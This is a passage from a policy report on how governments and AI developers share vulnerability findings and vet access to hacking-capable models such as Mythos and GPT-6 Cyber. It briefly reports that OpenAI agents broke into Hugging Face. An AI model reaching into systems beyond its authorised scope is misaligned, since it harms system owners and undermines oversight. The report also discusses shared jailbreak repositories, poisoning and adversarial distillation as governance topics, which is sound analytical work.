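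Limits on use matter more for these models than for most other things a company might show an official, because the NSA could have a tool that finds zero-days in other companies' software for 30 days. An agreement could allow officials to test the model but not to hunt for targets with it, or could require them to report every flaw they find. Without such a term, a developer that lends its model for review might be adding to the stockpile that the equities process is supposed to control. Three days after the order, the president issued a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, so the reviewers' colleagues are also prospective customers for the models.

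The Congressional Research Service says that companies may face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer stays out. Companies receive information about their own models less reliably than under the earlier testing arrangements, because the order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate" and the benchmark is secret.

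### Gold Eagle and the path of a report

The same order created a clearinghouse, a central body that collects reports of vulnerabilities, checks and ranks them, and passes them to those who can fix them. The White House (2026) launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle and said it was already receiving reports. The Treasury manages it with help from CISA and the Pentagon. A White House official told reporters that the clearinghouse would also use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws itself, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

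Reports are submitted through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The institute also houses the CERT Coordination Center, the reporting centre affected by the 2003 leaks. Officials and lawyers have described the following route.

1. Anyone may submit a flaw. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, a law firm's guide, explains that finders can stay anonymous or leave contact details if they want to join the discussion with the maker.
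2. Software checks the report, removes duplicates and ranks what remains.
3. If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it opens a case in VINCE, as Jamison (2026) writes in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The CERT Coordination Center's analysts can then work on it with the maker.
4. Engineers from industry and government decide what to fix first and help to fix it.
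5. VINCE publishes the flaw and the suggested remedy.

The accounts disagree about where a report goes first. Steptoe says reports enter through VINCE and then go to Gold Eagle. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, CISA wants people to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosures and treats Gold Eagle as an extra tool for AI-generated reports in bulk. For a company with an unpatched zero-day, the difference affects whether the first people to read the report work for a university or for the Treasury, and how many federal agencies see it before the software's maker does.

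Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other questions without public answers: which companies take part, how the clearinghouse chooses software to test, how long findings stay among the participants, and whether anyone has promised to write or install a fix. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that at launch, officials had begun collecting flaws but were still building a way to distribute them without leaks. The Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in 2027.

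The order does not mention the Vulnerabilities Equities Process either. Flaws that outsiders report for repair should fall under the exception for rapid disclosure. Flaws that the government discovers with Mythos look more like those the process was designed for, and the NSA advises on the clearinghouse. A public rule that every flaw entering Gold Eagle goes to the software's maker, whoever found it, would remove the doubt about which flaws will be disclosed.

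### Moussouris's objections

Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, thinks the clearinghouse could be useful, but that finding flaws was never the bottleneck and a new place to report them does not add anyone to repair them. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she compares a disclosure programme that lacks the capacity to process reports to an animal with no digestive system. The backlog at Anthropic supports her view. She also estimates, in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), that the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts for a programme of this size.

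She doubts that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate work, because it can coordinate only the people who join, and researchers elsewhere will scan whatever they like. One body also can't set the right order of repairs for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency, because they run different systems and face different risks. A store of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers, since breaking into it could be worth more than breaking into a thousand separate projects. She notes that CISA had recently left keys to its cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months.

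She objects to the Treasury because it lacks the trust that CISA and the CERT Coordination Center have built over years of working with researchers and software makers. It also has no experience coordinating disclosure. The government had a practical reason for choosing it, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos. But skill at protecting banks does not prepare the Treasury to negotiate with a volunteer who maintains a video decoder. Many such volunteers also live outside the United States, and the Pentagon's involvement as a partner may not reassure them.

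Moussouris sells advice on handling vulnerabilities, and other critics have commercial interests too. Dan Lorenc's company, Chainguard, runs its own coordination scheme, Athena. Lorenc considers the need to validate AI reports somewhat outdated because users of the new models have become better at filtering them, though the unreviewed batch that curl received in November suggests otherwise. He sees more value in the government telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Intelligence agencies know which industries hostile states are trying to break into, information that software makers usually lack when deciding what to patch first.

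Moussouris urged the government to record repair rates before the clearinghouse started, so that people could later tell whether it had helped. As of early December 2026, the agencies do not appear to have published such a baseline, or any count of the reports they had received and the flaws makers had fixed as a result. Gold Eagle may be working quietly, since a clearinghouse has good reasons not to describe secret flaws. But totals would not expose anyone, and without them companies have to trust that it is useful.

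### CISA's losses

Before Gold Eagle, CISA was the main agency American companies went to with a warning. It has little power to punish them, which made it easier to talk to. In August 2021 it set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which companies and agencies plan together and exchange warnings during an attack. A few months later, the group helped coordinate the response to Log4Shell. In January 2025 it published an AI playbook that explained what a company might include in a voluntary report of an incident or vulnerability and how CISA could use the report.

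CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. In January, its parent department dismissed the members of its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. In March, the department ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses without following the open-meeting rules that normally govern federal advisory groups. Alex Stamos, the security chief at the software firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should rebuild CISA and its relationships instead of recreating its work at the Treasury.

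The cuts can't explain the collapse of Automated Indicator Sharing, which happened years earlier. Their effect on more sensitive exchanges is harder to measure and could be larger. Those exchanges depend heavily on officials whom companies know personally, as the Conficker group's did. When such an official leaves, a company loses someone whose discretion it had tested, and the successor has to earn its trust. The end of the advisory council also removed a legal setting for private conversation, which new staff could not replace, however trustworthy they were.

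### Regulators and spies among the readers

Companies also worry about who else in the government will read a report. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that disclosing flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The worry is reasonable, because the Treasury contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. FS-ISAC, by contrast, keeps regulators out of its members' channels. The Treasury could similarly restrict regulators' access to the clearinghouse, but it would have to explain publicly what the restriction covered before a bank's lawyers could rely on it.

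Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might be most hesitant to share flaws that have no fix yet (*Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*). He cited the attack on the software company SolarWinds, in which Russian spies used its updates to enter its customers' networks. The US securities regulator sued SolarWinds and its security chief in 2023 over what they had told investors about security, and dropped the case two years later. No report to a security agency triggered the suit, but security chiefs may still remember it when someone asks them to put a weakness in writing.

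The Internet Governance Project, an academic group, objects to state involvement more generally. Its *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argues that government coordination gives officials a wider view of companies' algorithms and weights, and it favors industry-led disclosure, as in Project Glasswing. The objection applies more to the pre-release reviews than to the clearinghouse, which mainly needs information about software flaws. Glasswing also left a single company to choose who received the dangerous model.

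Keeping the NSA away from all of this would mean losing its expertise, and few organisations know as much about attacks. The agency can also act as a defender. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in how Windows checks digital certificates, and took public credit for the report, when it could have kept the flaw for spying. One disclosure can't show what the agency usually does, but it gives companies a better reason for confidence than a percentage they can't check.

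A department's record of protecting its own systems also matters. In November 2026 the Treasury's financial crimes bureau took some systems offline after a cyber incident, as Arghire (2026) reports in *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*. Nobody has publicly linked the incident to Gold Eagle, but a company deciding whether to leave an unrepaired zero-day with the Treasury would still want to know what went wrong.

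### What companies get in return

Useful answers from a government give companies a reason to keep reporting. In the repeated game, b falls to zero if the partner sends nothing back, and sharing is then not worthwhile however patient the company is. The Conficker group complained of roughly this situation, with information flowing only one way, but its volunteers carried on. In CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, OpenAI gave up some secrecy and learned of two flaws that it could fix the next day.

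Gold Eagle could offer something similar to a company that both writes and runs software. A bank that reports one flaw might hear early about ten others in programs it depends on. The exchange is less attractive to a frontier developer, because its own model already finds flaws and it needs maintainers to repair them. The government can give such a developer information it lacks, such as which of its findings hostile states are already exploiting. Much of that information is classified, so officials would need a routine way to release it quickly to people without a clearance.

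Legal protection also affects whether companies share information. When Gold Eagle launched, a White House official said it would be "fundamentally challenged" without the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information. That law was then due to expire at the end of September.

Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic had agreed to take part by the time Gold Eagle launched. Weeks earlier, the administration had forced it to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos offline, and it was in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, one of the clearinghouse's partners. Its participation is therefore weak evidence that it trusted the government. It knew of thousands of unrepaired flaws and needed help fixing them, and it may also have judged that staying out would make a difficult relationship worse. A company in that position will probably share the flaws it needs others to repair, but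 it has much less reason to volunteer a weakness in its own model.

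## What do rival AI developers tell one another?

A weakness that a developer would rather hide from the government may matter most to its competitors, because their models may have it too. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised the White House they would share information about safety risks with one another and with governments. The promise covered "dangerous or emergent capabilities" and attempts to get around safeguards. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

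### Scoring a promise from the outside

The White House did not set up a way to monitor the promise. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check it using what each company had published by the end of 2024. They turned the companies' eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and resolved the rest with their co-authors. On average, companies passed 53% of the tests.

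Four tests concerned information sharing. Nine of the 16 companies passed the test on sharing with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the test on sharing with governments, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 belonged to an information-sharing forum, since all had joined the institute's consortium, but only seven got credit for belonging to one that shares information about risks.

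Most of those seven got the credit because they were members of the Frontier Model Forum. At the end of 2024, the Forum's members had not yet signed a sharing agreement. According to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had by then explored briefings on work its members were already publishing, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on malicious users. The score therefore reflects membership more than candour. It could also understate how much some companies shared, because a company that shared in private and published nothing about it failed the test, even though companies had not promised to make their exchanges public.

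It is not much easier to hold developers to their safety frameworks, the policies they publish for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The standard was demanding, since even a framework that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

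Most of the frameworks qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Similar wording would make a promise to share information meaningless, because a developer that says it "may" warn its rivals can stay silent without breaking its promise. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues fear could weaken standards across the industry. These companies need to know what their rivals' models can do, but they may use that information to justify relaxing their own safeguards.

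### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all six members of the Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to exchange three kinds of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it | Likely attackers, methods of attack, cyber threat indicators |
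| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Hacking, help with biological or chemical weapons, acting autonomously |

A zero-day vulnerability that a model finds in someone else's browser fits none of these categories, but the model's ability to find it fits the third.

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. One of the nine permitted uses is generating training data to close a known safety gap, so a member could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to train its model to refuse them, but not to make the model better at hacking. The sender cannot see the recipient's training data, so it has to trust the recipient to follow this rule. The Forum says that its legal and technical systems keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but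 it has not explained how in its public updates.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement. Its examples were security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols, and none was a company's finding about what its own model could do. A jailbreak repository is useful because another developer can run every jailbreak in it against its own model. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts, which could come from either a defender or an attacker.

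By May the Frontier Model Forum was crediting the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but it did not describe any of them. Nor has it published how many reports members have sent, how soon after a discovery they sent them, or whether all six members contribute. The previous November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies, had called the details of the agreement's implementation and use "unclear", and the Forum's statements since then have clarified little. The public record does not show whether members exchange urgent warnings every week or summaries every few months.

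Publishing a yearly count of reports, the typical delay and the number of safeguards changed as a result would give attackers almost no useful information. The Cyber Threat Alliance has published a count of the research reports its members shared early. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies making voluntary promises publish what they have done to keep them, for example after six months.

The agreement also leaves out many developers. Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral and all Chinese developers were outside the Forum in mid-2026. In February the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May, and its *Publications* page listed no announcement of a trial by early September. The Forum may have begun one quietly, but there is no public evidence of it.

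Nvidia leads a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which had 37 founding members in July 2026, according to The Next Web. Microsoft joined, but the Forum's other five members did not. The split matters when an incident involves companies that don't share a group, as the break-in at Hugging Face did. OpenAI, whose agents broke in, belongs to the Forum, while Hugging Face belongs to the Alliance. The Chinese developer Z.ai, whose model helped investigate, belongs to neither. Each of the three knows something about the incident that the others could use.

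### Cooperation against copying

The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that by April 2026 three of the Forum's members, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had begun using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training a cheap model on the answers of a more powerful one. It is a normal technique when the powerful model's owner allows it, but the three companies accused Chinese competitors of doing it against their terms of service. One of the story's unnamed sources said US officials estimated that unauthorised copying cost American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

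*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, says the companies announced their cooperation. But The Star's report relies mostly on unnamed people, and only OpenAI confirmed its part. The companies had already made their complaint public. In February, OpenAI repeated its accusations against DeepSeek to Congress, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms.

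Copying is a security problem as well as a commercial one. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, explains that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier releases the model openly, criminals can use those abilities and no developer can cut off their access. Either concern would give the companies reason to cooperate, so their cooperation doesn't show how much they care about security when profit is not also at stake.

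The repeated game helps explain why a common adversary is an easier subject than a company's own model. In that game, a firm gained nothing directly from its own report. A report about a copier is different. Suppose a developer blocks a network of fake accounts that has been sending its model questions in bulk. The copier can move to a rival's model, train on that instead, and undercut both companies. If a warning helps the rival block the same accounts, it also protects the sender's sales. Call this benefit s. The lowest discount factor at which sharing lasts then becomes:

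δ ≥ (c + qL − s)/b

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the report costs 2 to prepare and has a 15% chance of misuse, which would do damage of 4. The sender's expected cost is then 2.6. If the direct benefit s is 3, the sender gains from sharing the report even if the rival never sends anything back. Now suppose the sender has a finding about its own model, with the same preparation cost and chance of misuse, but damage of 40 and no direct benefit. The expected cost of sharing it is 8. With b at 10, as before, sharing lasts only if the discount factor is at least 0.8.

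Sharing a finding about a new capability could well do a company much more damage. Rivals may learn from it which line of research has paid off, or officials may hear of it and restrict the model. Sharing a jailbreak probably carries an intermediate risk. It embarrasses the company whose model it defeats, but that company benefits when rivals share theirs in return. This may be why the Forum pointed to jailbreak repositories but gave no example of a shared capability finding.

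Developers do disclose what their models can do, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI with Astra, but they made those disclosures in public, where customers and investors could also see them. A confidential warning months earlier would have given rivals time to test and secure their own models, but it would have brought the sender no publicity. Such warnings may exist, since the Forum's agreement allows for them. Companies also want people to know that they cooperate against copiers, and OpenAI referred reporters to the memo it had sent to Congress. The difference between what developers share about adversaries and what they share about themselves may therefore be smaller than it appears in the public record.

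### Proposals for a wider exchange

Many security specialists want more than the Forum provides. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways to improve AI security, with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Information and incident sharing came second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. The paper calls for "dedicated, trusted systems" that connect AI companies, other industries and government. It also recommends that governments give developers classified intelligence about threats, and that people be vetted in a way that suits work with sensitive AI. Companies would then get intelligence in return for the information they disclose, and would know more about who was receiving that information.

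Three proposals would bring in more members in different ways.

| | AI ISAC | Threat fusion centre | Paris Peace Forum's network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | AI companies and the US government | Frontier developers and US security agencies | AI companies, security firms, researchers, civil society and public agencies from many countries |
| What they would share | Emerging threats | Classified intelligence, suspicious use, findings about capabilities | Analysis that members have published or choose to contribute |
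| Timing | As threats emerge | Daily | A yearly index, with briefings |
| Progress | Proposed July 2025; no start date as of February 2026 | Proposed July 2026 | First index planned for November 2026 |

#### An AI ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an ISAC for AI, which Homeland Security would lead. A developer could use it to warn both its rivals and the government. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) argues that this would help companies and the government respond to foreign spying, if Congress and the antitrust authorities clarified what companies could lawfully share. A government member could also tell developers about attacks that none of them had seen.

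The plan has made little visible progress. In February 2026 a senior CISA official said it had no timetable, and since July the Gold Eagle clearinghouse has done some of the same work. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reports that the administration left CISA out of the task force, and that experts thought this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. The exclusion also leaves CISA's parent department poorly placed to launch a new sharing body.

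Meserole prefers to strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating an institution. He runs one of those channels, so he has a stake in the choice. The Conficker group's quick start supports his point about speed. But a water company outside the Forum benefits from the trust among the Forum's six members only if one of them passes on a warning.

#### A threat fusion centre

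In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes a centre where cleared experts from developers and security agencies would combine classified intelligence with what companies see on their own systems. An agency may know which laboratory a hostile state is using for weapons research, while a developer may have noticed odd questions from accounts connected to that laboratory, and neither could recognise the danger alone. She argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff to combine the two kinds of information.

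Of the three proposals, hers asks the most of companies. They would hand over findings about their models' capabilities, suspicious patterns of use, and dangerous prompts and answers, though not identifiable user logs or proprietary information. In exchange, she sets out several protections:

- officials could not use the shared data to punish a company through regulation or law enforcement;
- a safe harbour would limit the liability of companies that took part in good faith;
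- the centre would collect no foreign intelligence of its own;
- companies and the government would govern it together.

These protections address the right fears, but they depend mostly on the government keeping its promises, and Hersman writes that trust between it and the developers is running low. The centre would also have trouble getting its knowledge to the people who need it. Normally only US citizens could get a clearance, and frontier developers employ many people who are not. A cleared employee might learn of a threat but be unable to describe it to the engineer who maintains the safeguards. Hersman suggests writing less classified versions of the information for wider use, which would help if officials produced them quickly. She would also start with biological threats because cyber threats already have better channels, so the centre might do little about hacking in its early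 years.

#### The Paris Peace Forum's network

The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) points out that nobody sees a whole attack. An AI developer sees someone ask its model for malicious code, but usually not whether the code worked. A network security company sees the traffic, and the maker of security software for individual computers sees the damage, but neither can normally tell whether the attacker used AI. The paper proposes a network, INTAiC, that would combine these companies' analyses into a yearly index of how much AI helps attackers and who suffers as a result.

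Members would keep control of their own data and could choose to contribute only what they had already published. This makes the network safe to join, but it also means that nobody has to reveal anything uncomfortable. The network could admit countries and civil society groups that an American security centre would exclude. An annual index could help a government decide which hospitals to protect first, but it would come too late to stop an attack already under way. The index would also be technically difficult to produce, because the different kinds of company have no agreed way to mark an incident as involving AI.

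### More members, less candour

All three proposals face the objection that people share less in a larger group. Suppose that admitting new members to the Forum's exchange raised the chance of misuse from 15% to 20%. For a secret whose misuse would cause a loss of 40, the average loss from sharing would rise from 8 to 10. The value of what members receive would have to rise from 10 to 12.5 to keep the threshold at 0.8. A security agency with intelligence about state hackers might contribute that much. A small company with nothing to report probably would not, even if it badly needed the warnings.

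A regulator could discourage candour out of proportion to its numbers, because it can punish a company without leaking anything. The same problem may arise in a body that developers create themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body modelled on the private regulator that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the companies had first wanted federal oversight. The brokers' regulator can fine and expel its members. If the new body had similar powers, a developer would hesitate to tell it about a weakness unless the staff who received warnings were separate from those who enforced the rules.

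The group could admit more members without losing candour by giving different members different information. The six developers could exchange working jailbreaks, infrastructure operators could receive only the signs of an attack, and the public could see yearly totals. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends deciding in advance who needs what, because under a vague mandate some recipients get too many irrelevant reports while others miss what they need. But somebody has to decide what leaves the inner group. If the developers decide, a hospital will hear about a dangerous capability only when the companies that built it are ready to disclose it. An independent staff with full access could decide instead, but the developers would then have to trust that staff with everything they now tell one another.

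## How do AI developers decide whom to trust with a dangerous model?

A developer that keeps a dangerous model from the public still has to choose who may use it. The closest precedent is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), through which Microsoft has, since 2008, told selected security firms about flaws in its products shortly before releasing its monthly fixes. Attackers study each fix to learn where the flaw was, so the firms use the early notice to update antivirus software and other defences first. MAPP had more than 100 member firms in March 2025, according to Microsoft (2025).

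### Microsoft's early warnings

To join Microsoft's program, a firm must sell products that protect Microsoft's customers, must not make tools for attacking networks, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. It must also declare any duty to report vulnerabilities to someone else. Microsoft gives firms without such a duty more notice as they build a track record.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly fixes | Members |
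|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Firms that a law or policy obliges to report vulnerabilities |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Other new members |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | Experienced members that share threat data |
| Validate | Not stated | Invited firms that test Microsoft's guidance |

Ten days after each release, members send Microsoft comments on the data. After thirty days, they list the flaws they built protections for and give figures on how those protections performed. Microsoft can suspend or expel a firm that does too little. These reports show whether a firm uses the warnings to protect customers, but a firm that files perfect reports could still pass the warnings to someone else.

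Because new warnings go out every month, even a small risk of a leak adds up. For example, if each of 100 firms had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a given month's warnings, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 70%. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement.

A suspected leak in 2025 was harder to trace. Attackers began exploiting two flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, on 7 July, the day before Microsoft released the first fixes. Dustin Childs of the security firm Trend Micro told reporters that members had received warnings about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The timing suggested a leak, but a researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, and the attackers could have found them independently. Microsoft blamed groups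 based in China, one of which used the flaws to spread ransomware, but the Chinese government denied involvement.

That month Microsoft cut back the advance notice of flaws it gave to firms in countries that make them report vulnerabilities to the government, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These firms, about a dozen of them Chinese, now get six hours' notice and no proof-of-concept code (code that demonstrates how to trigger a flaw). Under Microsoft's older rules, every new member got 24 hours. Windows Central concluded from the change that Microsoft had found a leak, but the company did not name a culprit.

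The new limit depends on where a firm is based, not on how it has behaved. A Chinese firm that has kept every secret for ten years gets the same six hours' notice as a newcomer. That is hard on honest firms, but honesty is little protection if a government can compel a firm to talk. China's 48-hour rule may not compel disclosure here, since its reporting duty falls on the maker of the flawed product. Short notice at least limits the damage, because a leak from the Entry tier gives attackers a six-hour lead, while a leak from the five-day tier could give them 120 hours.

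A leaked warning from Microsoft loses much of its value once customers install the fix, though Microsoft cannot take it back. An AI developer can revoke access to a model, because the model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Until it does, a customer who should not have been trusted can keep using the model to find new flaws in anyone's software.

### Project Glasswing

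When Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. The eleven named launch partners were the technology companies Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic promised them and about 40 other participants up to $100 million in free use of the model. After that, they would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

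On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and health services. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. The potential harm is a measure of how much a partner needs the model, but it is little evidence of whether the partner will use it properly. The check on proper use was a set of security requirements, which the announcement did not list. The countries included France, India, Japan and South Korea, and Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a press report that describes them as friendly to the United States.

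Anthropic said that after a month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, and that together they had found more than 10,000. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

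Outsiders cannot check most of these figures. The partners did their own counts of flaws, and Anthropic, which sells the model, added them up. The update also gave no total for how many of these flaws had been fixed. There is public evidence for some of the results, such as Mozilla's long list of Firefox fixes and a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

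At first, the partners' agreements limited what they could reveal. In May Anthropic relaxed the terms so that partners could share findings with one another, other companies, governments, the press and the public, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. A spokesperson said that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA" and that partners themselves had asked for the confidentiality protections. That is plausible, since a bank would not want its competitors to reveal its weaknesses. But a partner that found a flaw in a widely used component also needed to warn its other users. Sending every warning through Anthropic would have caused delays as the number of findings grew.

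### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

Anthropic could choose Glasswing's partners one by one because there were so few, whereas OpenAI mostly let defenders apply. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is based on the idea that users should get more access as evidence grows that they can be trusted. On 30 April 2026, OpenAI announced a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised hacking model, and required applicants to submit credentials and describe their plans. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos in much the same way, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Cyber-Restrictions-2026* (2026).

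In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products, and in August it split access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. It gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the outside filters that screen cyber requests. Daybreak Red provides models trained for offensive testing, in which defenders carry out authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses.

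Wrongly admitting someone to Daybreak Red is a much bigger mistake than wrongly admitting them to Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and only 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still refused nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Daybreak Red users could reach, completed 95.0%.

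OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, monitors what they do, and requires them to declare that their work is authorised. From September, individual users also needed hardware security keys, physical devices that make an account harder to steal. OpenAI forbids members from sharing or selling their access, or testing systems without the owner's permission. Security companies that want to offer the models' abilities to customers must join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI opened to approved firms such as Accenture.

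OpenAI kept tighter control of its next models. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that the company limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work. On 5 November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, at first for a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, OpenAI used the model to find at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox and to write exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux. For the release, OpenAI made identity checks stricter and increased monitoring, including of the model itself. It had also used a simulation of the Hugging Face incident to train the model to stay within the systems a user names.

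### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began a similar scheme in spring 2026 and replaced it with a larger one on 6 October. The new programme covers several of the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme's three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
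| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on systems, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews were running late | None |
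| Who reviews | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with the US government |

An individual must show a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must provide evidence of its skill and standing, such as professional certificates or a client reference, and attest that it checks its staff's backgrounds. Anthropic relies on the applicant's word for some of these controls and enforces others in software. For example, if an organisation using Anthropic's own developer platform exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days.

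By default, members must let Anthropic keep records of their use so it can watch for misuse, which means they have to trust the company too. A security team's sessions may show which of its own systems are weak and how to get into them. A developer with thousands of such customers therefore holds something close to a private list of unrepaired flaws, which its staff could misuse or a thief could steal.

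OpenAI's members raised a commercial version of this worry in autumn 2026. The company had told people who used Daybreak Blue on personal accounts that it would use their data to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some feared that OpenAI would train models on their methods and then compete with them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse. This contradicted what the company had first told users, and members had no obvious way to check which was right.

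Developers can also let people benefit from a dangerous model without using it directly. Since August 2026, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product have been able to get their code scanned by Claude Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower when users receive only specific outputs. Anthropic therefore has to vet fewer people closely, but some vetting is still needed because a list of flaws would also help an attacker who submitted someone else's code.

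### Mistakes in both directions

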